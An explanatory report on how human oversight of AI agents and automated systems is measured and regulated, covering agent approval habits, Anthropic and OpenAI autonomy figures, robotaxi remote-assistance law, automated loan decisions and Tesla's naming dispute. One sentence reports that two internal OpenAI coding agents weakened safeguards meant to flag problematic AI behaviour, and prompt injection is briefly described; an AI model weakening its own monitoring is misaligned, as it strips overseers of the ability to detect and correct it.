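A user who clicks "yes" to every request is an approver under Feng and colleagues' definition, because the level depends on when the agent stops, not on what the user does next. They list preventing "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open question for Level 4. They also point out that an agent that can earn money after one simple approval has similar risks to one that needs no approval.

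Their proposed test of autonomy wouldn't detect the problem. In an "assisted evaluation", an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it fails, a standby user gives approvals and refusals in the next round, then more substantial help in later rounds, until the agent reaches a target success rate. An agent that can't continue without a click would fail the first round. It could pass the second with a user who approves everything, and so be rated Level 4 even though nobody had exercised any judgement.

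Zheng and colleagues' scale does slightly better, because someone who accepts every request without reading it doesn't have their "eyes on" the work, and the organisation is then breaking its own rule. But A3 records only what the organisation authorised, so readers need separate evidence that anyone is looking.

Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *the human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If refusals were random, users would approve every prompt in 45% of tasks with 11 prompts. Approving everything in a single task is therefore probably ordinary behaviour.

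A user who approves 93% of an agent's requests may be reviewing them carefully or carelessly. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests and seven are bad. A careful user refuses those seven and approves the rest. A user who refuses seven at random has the same approval rate, but catches on average about one bad request for every 200 requests reviewed. To tell the two apart, a company would have to know how many bad requests users let through, which it could estimate by planting harmless fake ones.

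The programmer Simon Willison thinks constant approval prompts tire people out without making agents safe, and he prefers auto mode. He notes that, on the figures he discusses, auto mode would not have prevented the action in 11% of cases. He worries less about accidental deletions than about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A tired human approver could easily miss those instructions as well.

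### What Claude Code's users do

The largest body of evidence on these habits is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which draws on two kinds of data. For Claude Code, the researchers could follow whole sessions, but nearly all of that work is programming. For other companies' agents built on Claude, they sampled 998,481 tool calls at random. These are single actions, such as running code or sending a message, and the researchers couldn't join them into sessions. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, so Claude classified it.

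Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.)

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, with new users checking each action beforehand and experienced ones letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. The website task makes this plausible, because the developer's refusal under the default became an interruption under the other two settings. But Anthropic measured how each habit varies with experience, not whether the same people have both, so the figures don't show that the people who approve automatically are the ones who interrupt.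 Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

Not every interruption is an act of oversight. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Others interrupted because they found Claude slow, stuck or excessive (17%), or because they already had enough help to carry on alone (7%).

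On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. When Claude stopped itself, it offered a choice between approaches 35% of the time and sought approval or confirmation only 11% of the time. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the user was more often a consultant than an approver, and one session could easily include both roles.

The study found that Claude Code's longest turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. These figures are for the 99.9th percentile, so only about one turn in a thousand lasted that long. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds. Turn length is also a poor measure of unattended work, because a user may watch all 45 minutes or leave after 10 seconds. A faster model would also finish the same job in a shorter turn and appear less autonomous.

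Anthropic estimated that, for agents built by other companies, 73% of tool calls had a human in the loop in some way and 0.8% of actions were irreversible. The share of tool calls with some human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

These shares are probably too high. Staff checks found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, it could misclassify a message that a person wrote and an agent only moderated. The shares may also miss some involvement, because a customer's staff could review the work later without Anthropic seeing it.

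### "Without human intervention" at OpenAI

OpenAI and Anthropic have also measured how much of their own research their agents do. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". This term makes human oversight clearer than most autonomy labels do, because interns have supervisors. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

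OpenAI measured how often the agents succeed using what it calls an agentic classifier, an AI system that judges whether an agent completed the task a researcher gave it. Over the previous six months, someone had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

A November sequel with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), gives the estimated success rates that sound most like "unaided" work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports them as follows.

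| Time a person would need | Completed without human intervention, March | Completed without human intervention, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

"Unaided" here means that nobody intervened between the assignment and the result. A researcher still chose the task and could judge the result afterwards. The figure also doesn't show whether anyone was watching. OpenAI describes interventions as a form of "human steering", which suggests that it means corrections more than routine clicks on "approve". If every approval counted, an agent's rate would depend heavily on its permission setting.

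Some of the other 65% of the longer tasks in October succeeded with human help. Suppose agents attempt 100 such tasks, completing 35 alone and 40 with some help, and failing at 25. A company could truthfully publish an unaided rate of 35%, a success rate of 75%, or the fact that just over half of the successes involved a person.

OpenAI's September charts exclude tasks with an uncertain outcome. If a classifier labelled 35 of 100 tasks successful, 35 failed and 30 uncertain, the reported success rate would be 50%, although only 35% of all the tasks were labelled successful.

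The agents' success also varied with the type of work. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded without intervention 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code for running and serving models. At those rates, a team that went from an equal split between the two jobs to four monitoring tasks for every coding task would see its overall rate rise from 52% to 68% with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they assign, so the doubling since March may not be due to better agents alone.

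### What it means that Claude "led" 26% of the work

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee its actions and how they divide their computing power. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the first measure uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works entirely by itself. Claude "leads" at AL4, completing most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervise.

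By that definition, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. It arranged them in a tree of 542 categories, of which 378 were the most specific. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

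The percentage therefore depends on how much weight each category gets. If all 378 categories counted equally, Claude would lead about 98 of them, but one category might take up a few hours a month and another most of a team's time. The percentage also depends on how well Claude recognises supervision in a written record. In the February study, Claude's known error was to see human involvement that wasn't there. If the September grader made the same error, 26% would be too low. But a task can also look unsupervised because the supervisor talked to a colleague in the corridor and left no record.

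The word "led" still allows people a large role. A car that needed the same supervision would be at SAE's Level 2, not its Level 4. At Feng and colleagues' Level 4, the user approves consequential actions. At Zheng and colleagues' A4, nobody approves individual steps, and Epoch AI's AL4 has a supervisor. A company that advertised a "Level 4" agent could mean any of these.

Software also does much of the supervising at Anthropic. According to IT之家, one monitoring system checks agents' actions before they run and blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions in August. Another reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. Human reviewers see the 50 or so with the highest priority. Individual researchers may watch their own agents much more closely, but these figures don't cover that.

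Automated monitoring needs protection from the agents it monitors. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

### Why a ratio of people to agents means little

In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or 24.8 hours of agent time per person per day, counting eight hours as a workday. This ratio doesn't show how many agents each person oversaw. One agent running day and night would nearly account for it, as would 12 agents that each ran for about two hours while one user tried to keep up with them all.

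A robotaxi company has a fixed number of cars on any given day, whereas a user can start another agent in seconds. Agents can also start subagents to handle parts of a task. If an agent divides a job among ten subagents, the ratio changes from one person per agent to one person per eleven agents, even if the job and the user's part in it stay the same. OpenAI includes subagents when it counts how many agents a researcher runs at once.

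Agent use also varies widely between people, so dividing the number of agents by the number of researchers would not describe individual workloads well. EconoTimes puts the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, and use at the 90th percentile at $23,000 a day.

The number of decisions each person faces is more informative than the ratio of people to agents. Suppose the developer from the earlier example runs six agents at once, each on a similar hour-long task. The ratio is one to six under every permission setting, but the developer has to make 72 decisions an hour by default (one every 50 seconds), 18 in auto mode (one every three minutes and 20 seconds) and 12 with no permission checks. The default setting requires the most human approval, but it also leaves the least time to read each request.

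## Legal duties that depend on the human role

In some areas of law, a company's obligations can change if a person oversees its system, even someone who may contribute very little to the result, such as a developer who has to approve an agent's action every 50 seconds. In California, a company needs a special permit for a car designed to drive itself, but not for one that its driver must supervise throughout. In the European Union, a bank that lets software refuse loans has duties it can avoid if an employee makes the decision. In both cases, regulators and courts have to decide how far to trust the company's account of what the person does.

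### Which cars need an autonomous vehicle permit

Existing California law defines autonomous technology as technology that can drive a vehicle without "active physical control or monitoring by a human operator", according to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis of a state bill on self-driving cars. The state's permit rules cover cars with this technology if they meet SAE's Level 3, 4 or 5. The rules do not cover Level 2 systems because they need constant supervision.

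Suppose two companies each send a car through San Francisco with an employee at the wheel. One car has Level 2 software and the other is a Level 4 prototype. A pedestrian would see no difference, but under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the testing rules of April 2026, only the company with the prototype must do the following:

- obtain a testing permit and show that it could pay $5 million in damages;
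- train its test drivers and name them to the department, which requires a good driving record;
- submit a description of its safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk;
- carry members of the public free of charge.

The company must cover at least 100,000 miles in tests before it can charge for driverless rides, according to the law firm Covington. Tesla's Bay Area service resembles the Level 2 car in this example, with an employee at the wheel using Full Self-Driving (Supervised). If the department classified that software as autonomous, Tesla could not charge for the rides under a testing permit.

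A company can't avoid the rules by putting an employee in a Level 4 prototype, because under the regulation a person who monitors the car and stands ready to take over does not change its classification. A company also couldn't get a driverless permit for a car that needs constant watching from a remote centre, because the applicant must certify that the technology meets Level 4 or 5.

California's older rules expressly excluded driver-assistance systems that need active monitoring. California DMV (2025) proposed deleting that exclusion, and the final text omits it. Level 2 systems are still outside the permit rules, but only because they don't fit the definition of an autonomous vehicle. Evidence about what a system can do therefore matters more than it did under the older rules.

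### Evidence beyond the company's own classification

California's regulation lets the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) challenge the SAE level that a manufacturer chooses. The DMV may use "any relevant information" to judge whether a car has Level 3, 4 or 5 features. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department added the manufacturer's demonstrations, reports from other agencies, and media sources as examples of such information to make the rule clearer.

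Suppose a company classifies its software as Level 2, then publishes a video of a car crossing a city with nobody in the driver's seat. A federal crash report describes an automated driving system in use, and a newspaper interviews passengers who rode without an employee. The department could consider all of this. The video might be weak evidence, since someone could have been supervising from a car behind. The company would have more difficulty disputing the crash report, because it would have filed the report itself.

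The regulation doesn't specify how to weigh each kind of evidence, and the department "may" use the evidence but does not have to. The definition also combines two tests, since a car can qualify either because it can drive without supervision or because its maker designed it with that goal. These tests can produce different results as Level 2 software improves.

If a system makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, an owner who drives that far in a year would have nothing serious to correct on nearly every trip. The maker could still insist that it designed the system for supervised use, while a regulator could argue that the system can drive alone. The regulation sets no error rate at which a car stops needing supervision. Frequent use doesn't settle the matter either. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) notes that the system is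 still Level 2 and that the person at the wheel remains responsible.

California can therefore examine a company's classification, although the company still classifies first. Under the 2018 rules, the department could only suspend or revoke a permit. According to the California State Assembly, it can now also order a company to have a test driver or support worker on board a driverless car.

### Duties of remote assistants and remote drivers

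California's legal definitions of a remote assistant and a remote driver closely follow SAE's. A remote assistant may give the car advice and new goals or tasks, while anyone who brakes, steers, accelerates or changes gear remotely in real time is a remote driver.

Legal duties depend more on what someone does than on their job title. Tesla's remote assistance operators would need a remote driver's permit to steer its driverless test cars in California, even at 10 mph. Waymo's 2 mph tool for moving a stopped car is harder to classify, because it is unclear who chooses the steering angle.

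The definitions apply to both testing and commercial service. The table gives the duties in the testing rules.

| Duty | Remote assistant | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Valid driving licence | Licence for the type of vehicle, held for three years, plus an individual state permit |
| Training | Certified for each type of request | Certified for each type of driving task |
| Driving record | No minimum standard | No more than one violation point, no at-fault crash causing injury or death, and no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years |
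| Working hours | No specific limit | Limits for heavy commercial vehicles only |
| Stopping the vehicle | Must be able to stop it and keep it stopped | Must be able to stop it and keep it stopped |
| Emergency line | Company's remote staff must answer within 30 seconds | Company's remote staff must answer within 30 seconds |

The emergency line must be free for public agencies, and the person who answers must know the vehicle's situation. A separate voice link in the car must connect to someone with the same knowledge within 30 seconds. These requirements have applied since July 2026 to companies seeking or renewing driverless testing permits for vehicles under 10,001 pounds. A general call centre that could only take a message wouldn't satisfy them.

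An assistant must be able to bring the car to a controlled stop in its path and prevent it from driving on by itself. This power goes beyond advice, and Waymo's phrase "advice, not control" omits it.

The department originally proposed individual permits for both drivers and assistants, and SFMTA reported that San Francisco supported the plan. The department dropped the permits for assistants after companies argued that assistants don't drive. It added that frequent staff changes would make the permits burdensome. Companies must still keep each assistant's licence details and a list of the requests that assistant may answer.

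Whether this distinction makes sense depends on the request. An assistant who checks for a forgotten umbrella has little need for a clean driving record, but one who interprets a stopped school bus may influence the car's behaviour as much as a driver would. The regulation's list of driving tasks, like SAE's, includes recognising and classifying objects, but the California DMV accepts the industry's view that the car "retains continuous control" while an assistant guides it.

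Limits on driving hours are also uneven. A remote driver of a heavy truck may drive for 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but the California State Assembly notes that remote drivers of lighter vehicles have no equivalent limit. Taxi drivers in the state can't drive more than 12 hours in 24 without a six-hour break. A company that uses remote drivers must describe how it manages fatigue, so the state has some information about long shifts even where it sets no maximum.

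California doesn't set an operator-to-machine ratio either. It requires companies to explain how they assign requests and decide how many assistants they need at a given time. This could be more useful than a single ratio because it covers surges in demand, but only if the department checks whether the method works.

An earlier version of State Senator Dave Cortese's bill was much stricter. It would have required at least one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles, according to the analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 1246*. If that rule had covered every car in Waymo's February fleet of 3,000, the company would have needed 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. The digest of the final law in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) mentions no ratio. The law does require enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions, but that capacity is useful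 only if there are people to conduct the sessions.

*DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a November proposal that would instead let the District of Columbia's regulator set staffing ratios and limit remote operators' hours. The regulator could at least change the ratios as the cars need less help.

"Monitor" also has a narrower meaning in California's rules than in ordinary speech. An autonomous car must be able to drive without anyone monitoring its driving, but a company testing driverless cars must continuously monitor their status and communication links. Zoox's staff could therefore monitor the fleet in this second sense without watching the road.

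### Staff and licences abroad

California accepts driving licences from other countries, as the department confirmed to the California State Assembly, so remote staff can work abroad. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo acknowledged that some of its assistants work in the Philippines. Senator Markey objected that distant staff might act on outdated information, and raised concerns about cybersecurity and American jobs.

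In his letter of 31 March, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance across the industry. He conceded that remote assistance staff aren't inherently unsafe and may provide useful redundancy, but he found that companies' standards for location, qualifications and delay vary widely.

Waymo's reported delays only weakly support a ban on overseas assistants, because the extra delay is typically 100 milliseconds each way, which is small compared with the seconds a complete answer takes. An outdated picture could also mislead an assistant in any country.

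Markey's concern about qualifications is stronger. A foreign licence shows that someone may drive in another country, but not that they know when an American driver must stop for a school bus. California's regulation requires training on the automated system, the procedure for passing on difficult cases, and the remote tools, but doesn't mention traffic law in that list. A company must also assess whether each assistant is ready for a particular type of request, and a sensible assessment would cover any traffic laws involved.

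Proposals to restrict where staff work have become narrower. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), a carmakers' association, opposed a draft rule that would have required all remote staff to work within California, arguing that the requirement had no apparent safety benefit. The earlier version of Cortese's bill would have required assistants as well as drivers to work in the United States and hold a California licence.

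The version that became law on 30 September 2026 is narrower still. From July 2028, remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid for driving in California, according to CalMatters. The digest does not extend these requirements to remote assistants.

Of the seven companies that replied to Markey, only Tesla described remote driving, and its two remote centres are already in the United States. Waymo can apparently keep its assistants in the Philippines as long as their work does not count as driving. The new law may therefore move few existing jobs, but it gives companies another reason to classify borderline work as assistance.

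### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has a legal role for someone who oversees an autonomous vehicle from outside. A 2021 amendment to its Road Traffic Act defines this *Technische Aufsicht*, or technical supervisor, as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve its manoeuvres.

German law requires a vehicle that can't continue under its normal rules to propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if doing so would not endanger traffic. The vehicle must also check any manoeuvre that the supervisor specifies and refuse it if it would endanger people. Companies also describe this ability to reject bad human instructions in their letters.

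The supervisor must respond to technical warnings, deactivate the system when necessary, and contact the passengers if the vehicle has come to a safe stop. The vehicle's keeper must ensure that someone carries out these duties and that liability insurance covers the supervisor. A 2022 ordinance also requires the supervisor to have a suitable engineering degree or technician's qualification, a driving licence, and training from the manufacturer.

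California requires much less technical education for an assistant who may do similar work. Germany's system also makes responsibility clearer, because approving a manoeuvre is one of the supervisor's legal duties even though the software performs the manoeuvre. A qualified engineer could still misread a school bus, and a shortage of engineers could leave vehicles waiting for approval.

The German title "technical supervisor" is an ambiguous label. The supervisor does not have to watch the road continuously, so the job is closer to remote assistance with legal duties than to supervision in SAE's sense. Someone who reads only the title might expect much closer attention than the law requires.

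### One loan refusal under three laws

A similar problem arises when software makes decisions about people. Suppose someone applies for an €8,000 loan. The lender's software scores the application at 54 points, below the required 60, and recommends refusal. An employee sees the score and clicks to confirm the refusal. The employee can override the software but has only two minutes for each application, cannot see the applicant's documents, and has never changed a result.

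Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the applicant explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the applicant can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

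Article 22 probably still applies to the refusal despite the employee's click. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require a reviewer to have real influence, with the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. This employee is formally able to change the result but doesn't have the information needed to judge it.

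In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. If an outside agency had supplied the 54 points, the agency could also be subject to Article 22, even if a bank employee confirmed the decision with a routine click.

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 contains a similar test. A decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The refusal relied almost entirely on a profile, so the employee's involvement would probably not be meaningful.

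The consequences are lighter in the UK. Since February 2026, companies have been able to make most significant automated decisions without meeting one of the EU's three exceptions, although stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. The lender must still tell the applicant about the decision, allow them to respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request.

By contrast, Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include most software that assesses individuals' creditworthiness, whether or not a person approves the result. The system's maker must design it so that people can understand its limits, recognise their tendency to trust it too much, and override its output. The lender must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties for credit scoring from 2 August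 2026 to 2 December 2027.

| Law | Effect of the employee's approval | What the lender must do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably none, since the employee has no real influence | Meet one of three exceptions and provide the required safeguards |
| UK Act of 2025 | Probably none, since the involvement is not meaningful | Inform the applicant and allow a response, a challenge and human intervention |
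| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Does not determine whether the duty applies | From December 2027, assign oversight to someone able to exercise it |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve every loan, so a lender might satisfy it by letting software decide routine cases while trained staff look for patterns of error and stop the system when necessary. Each refusal could still count as a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Human oversight of a system and human involvement in one decision are therefore separate requirements, and a company that claims to have a "human in the loop" may have met only one.

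Human review after a complaint doesn't make the original decision any less automated. If an applicant appeals a refusal and an employee reads the documents, the second decision may have meaningful human involvement.

As with a coding agent's requests, a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, but it is stronger evidence when there are more cases. Suppose 2% of recommended refusals contain a mistake that a careful reviewer would notice. Such a reviewer would have about a 36% chance of finding no mistakes in 50 refusals, but almost no chance of finding none in 1,000. If mistakes are that common, the employee's record over thousands of cases is strong evidence of rubber-stamping. If the software almost never makes a mistake that a person could catch, the same record is weaker evidence, and the time and information available for each review matter more.

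### Why companies describe the human role differently

The lender and the software's seller may have opposite reasons to misdescribe the same employee's role. The seller can attract customers by advertising "fully automated" lending decisions and treating the two-minute review as a formality. The lender can try to avoid Article 22 by calling that review a human decision. Presto had the same incentive as the seller when it told investors that its software eliminated human order taking.

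With cars, a single company can have both incentives. It may emphasise the person at the wheel to avoid California's permit rules, which don't cover systems that need constant supervision. If it also has remote staff, it may prefer to play down their role, because remote assistants don't need a remote driver's permit and, under the 2028 law, don't have to work in the United States. Such descriptions can still be accurate. Full Self-Driving (Supervised) requires a driver's attention, and most remote assistance probably stops short of driving.

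The loan example also shows that the existence of a reviewer is, by itself, poor evidence of meaningful oversight. A regulator would learn more from the lender's records of how long employees spent on each case, which documents they opened, and how often they changed the result. Those records would be the same however the seller and the lender described the employee's click.

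## Rules against misleading names

The California DMV also licenses carmakers and dealers, and can discipline them for misleading advertisements. It used this power against Tesla over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The case took nearly three and a half years from accusation to decision.

### The accusation and Tesla's defence

The department filed California DMV's *Accusation* (2022) against Tesla's dealer licence in July 2022, alongside a parallel case against its manufacturer's licence. (The department's later press releases date the accusations to November 2023.) It objected to four things that Tesla had published, mainly on its website, between May 2021 and July 2022:

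- the name "Autopilot";
- the name "Full Self-Driving Capability";
- a sentence about a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat";
- a description of a journey in which the owner gets in, names a destination and steps out at the entrance, leaving the car to park itself.

The department argued that these words presented the cars as autonomous, which they were not. California law forbids dealers to make statements that they know, or with reasonable care should know, are misleading, so the department did not have to prove that Tesla meant to deceive anyone.

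Tesla had also published a disclaimer that the features required active supervision and did not make the car autonomous. The department replied that the disclaimer contradicted the claims and did not "cure the violation".

In December 2023 Tesla responded that the DMV had known about the names "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving Capability" since 2016, and had implicitly approved both by not acting. Tesla also claimed a free-speech right to use the names, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). In June 2024 an administrative judge refused to dismiss the case but did not rule on its merits. Tesla argued in July 2025 that it was entitled to a jury, the Daily Journal's *Tesla says 7th Amendment bans DMV trial over Autopilot advertising* (2025) reported. The hearing went ahead in Oakland from 21 to 25 July before Administrative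 Law Judge Juliet Cox.

### Why both names broke the law

Cox found that "Full Self-Driving Capability" was "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual", according to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*. Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take the name literally. In her decision, quoted by the Daily Dot, Cox concluded that a reasonable consumer probably would believe the car could travel safely "without a human driver's constant, undivided attention". Tesla also defended the "no action required" sentence as a statement about the future, but the sentence was in the present tense.

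"Autopilot" was a harder case. An aircraft's autopilot also needs a pilot, and Tesla had long said it intended that comparison. Cox accepted that the name was not unambiguously false, but she placed it in "a long but unlawful tradition" of companies using ambiguity to mislead consumers while keeping some deniability about what they meant.

This second finding matters more for other autonomy labels, because few of them are plainly false. "Remotely monitored" and "unsupervised" each have a reading that a company could defend. Under Cox's reasoning, a defensible reading doesn't protect the company if reasonable customers are likely to adopt a false one. A regulator would still need evidence of how customers understand the label. Cox considered surveys, and Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla's own poll found about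 a third of buyers at least partly confused.

### A smaller penalty and a new lawsuit

Cox proposed suspending both of Tesla's licences for 30 days. She rejected financial restitution because the case had not established a measurable loss to buyers.

On 16 December 2025 the department adopted her findings but reduced the penalty. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) states that the department permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturer's licence, which would have stopped production at Tesla's factory in Fremont. The dealer licence would be suspended only if Tesla failed to deal with the term "Autopilot" within 60 days. Some news reports gave 90 days, which Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Faces California Sales Halt Over Marketing of Autopilot* (2025) describes as the delay before a suspension could begin, to allow for an appeal or compliance.

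Tesla discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada in January 2026. On 17 February, the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that it would not suspend Tesla's licence. It required no further change to "Full Self-Driving" because Tesla had already renamed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" after the accusations.

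Tesla complied, but in a complaint dated 13 February it asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to vacate the department's order. Tesla argues that the department never proved any consumer was actually confused. According to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, Tesla also says nobody can buy or use the features without encountering repeated warnings. No court appears to have ruled on the suit yet.

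Tesla's warnings make it less likely that an owner would set off believing that the car needed no driver. They are a weaker defence against the charge of misleading shoppers, who may choose a Tesla over a rival because of the name of its driving system, long before reading a manual. Advertising law is also meant to protect that choice.

Tesla's demand for proof of actual confusion would make such cases much harder to bring, as a separate lawsuit by buyers shows. The buyers accuse Tesla of misrepresenting whether its cars had the hardware for full self-driving. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that let thousands of them sue together. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the judges saw too many individual questions about what each buyer had read before buying. The judges did not decide whether Tesla's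 claims were false, and the buyers have asked the full court to reconsider.

A regulator can judge an advertisement by its likely effect, without having to trace who saw it. But the California case ended without compensation for any buyer, and Tesla had been using the name "Full Self-Driving" for about nine years when the case was decided.

### What adding "(Supervised)" changed

"Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is a clear improvement on "Full Self-Driving Capability" because it indicates that someone must watch the car. Putting this correction in the name also makes it harder to miss than a disclaimer elsewhere on the website.

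The remedy is still hard to reconcile with the department's 2022 argument that a disclaimer does not cure a false claim it contradicts. The department accepted a name that contains both the claim and its contradiction. Cox had noted the new wording and thought that clarifying its marketing further would not burden Tesla. The department could have asked for a name without "Self-Driving" in it.

European officials got Tesla to change its software's name to "Tesla Assisted Driving". Dutch regulators approved a more restrictive version of the software in April 2026 but emphasised that a car with it "is not self-driving", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). Germany's transport ministry also objected to the old name, arguing that the system only supports the driver's steering, braking and acceleration. Salisbury (2026), in *Tesla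 Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*, describes the change as a calculated move to win votes for approval across the EU. European governments could withhold approval, whereas California doesn't require an autonomous vehicle permit for Level 2 software, so its Department of Motor Vehicles had to prove a violation.

Neither new name indicates how often a driver must act. "Supervised" accurately describes both software that needs correcting on every commute and software that needs it once a year. The word doesn't help a buyer tell which of two supervised systems demands more work, or an owner tell whether an update has made the software better or worse.

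The remedy also left "unsupervised" undefined. A customer who has learned that "supervised" means a person must watch could reasonably conclude that "unsupervised" means nobody is watching. Tesla had begun using the word for its robotaxis less than four weeks before the department closed its case, and its usage doesn't rule out an employee in a following car. The department had little reason to address this, since its case concerned software for private owners and Tesla's Bay Area service still had drivers. But accepting "supervised" made "unsupervised" sound more precise than it is.

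### Reserved words in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers reserve words, symbols and marks for vehicles authorised as self-driving. A business commits an offence if it uses a reserved term to promote an unauthorised vehicle to customers. Prosecutors don't have to show that the term misled anyone. A second offence covers marketing likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, so a company can't get around the reserved terms by inventing a new one.

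In 2025 the government consulted on a list of terms that included "self-driving" and "driverless". If it reserves "self-driving" for authorised cars, using the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" for an unauthorised car would be unlawful, even though the name includes "Supervised".

The system was not yet fully working in autumn 2026. The government had planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027, and the safety principles that will guide authorisation were still a draft when the transport technology association ITS UK published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* in September 2026. Until those principles are final, there can be no authorised vehicles to which the reserved words could apply.

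Under the Act, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if its equipment is in control and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. So a robotaxi isn't travelling autonomously while someone in a following car watches it with a finger on a stop button. However, authorisation depends on whether a vehicle is designed for and capable of autonomous travel, not on how its owner staffs a particular trip. A company could therefore call an authorised car "driverless" while an employee watched it continuously.

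### Banned words in China

Chinese regulators first set a general rule in February 2025, when they issued *智能网联汽车产品准入、召回及软件在线升级管理与技术指南*, a guide to approving, recalling and updating connected cars. The guide forbids companies to name or market a Level 2 system in words that imply it can be used as an automated driving system, or that it has functions it lacks. Companies must also give consumers truthful and complete information about the system's level, abilities and limits.

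The better-known ban on particular words came at a meeting with nearly 60 carmakers' representatives on 16 April 2025, weeks after a fatal crash. The industry ministry told them not to advertise driver assistance as "smart driving" or "autonomous driving", according to a transcript described in Reuters' *China bans 'smart' and 'autonomous' driving terms from vehicle ads* (2025). The ministry's own announcement was more general, requiring companies to define their systems' limits clearly and avoid exaggeration, according to *Chinese Regulator Forbids Carmakers From Overhyping Smart Driving Features* (Xiao, 2025). The word ban therefore seems to have been an official instruction on how to follow the February guide, rather than a published law.

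Companies had good reason to obey anyway. Energy Connects' *China Reining In Smart Driving Tech Weeks After Fatal Crash* reports that false claims about assisted driving could bring fines of up to ten times the cost of the advertisement. The ministry also decides whether companies can sell new models.

A ban on specific words quickly removes the most misleading ones, but similar words can survive. China's car industry uses the abbreviation NOA for software that follows a navigation route. In July 2026, Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) explained it as "navigation-assisted driving", while Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) still spelled it out as "Navigate on Autopilot".

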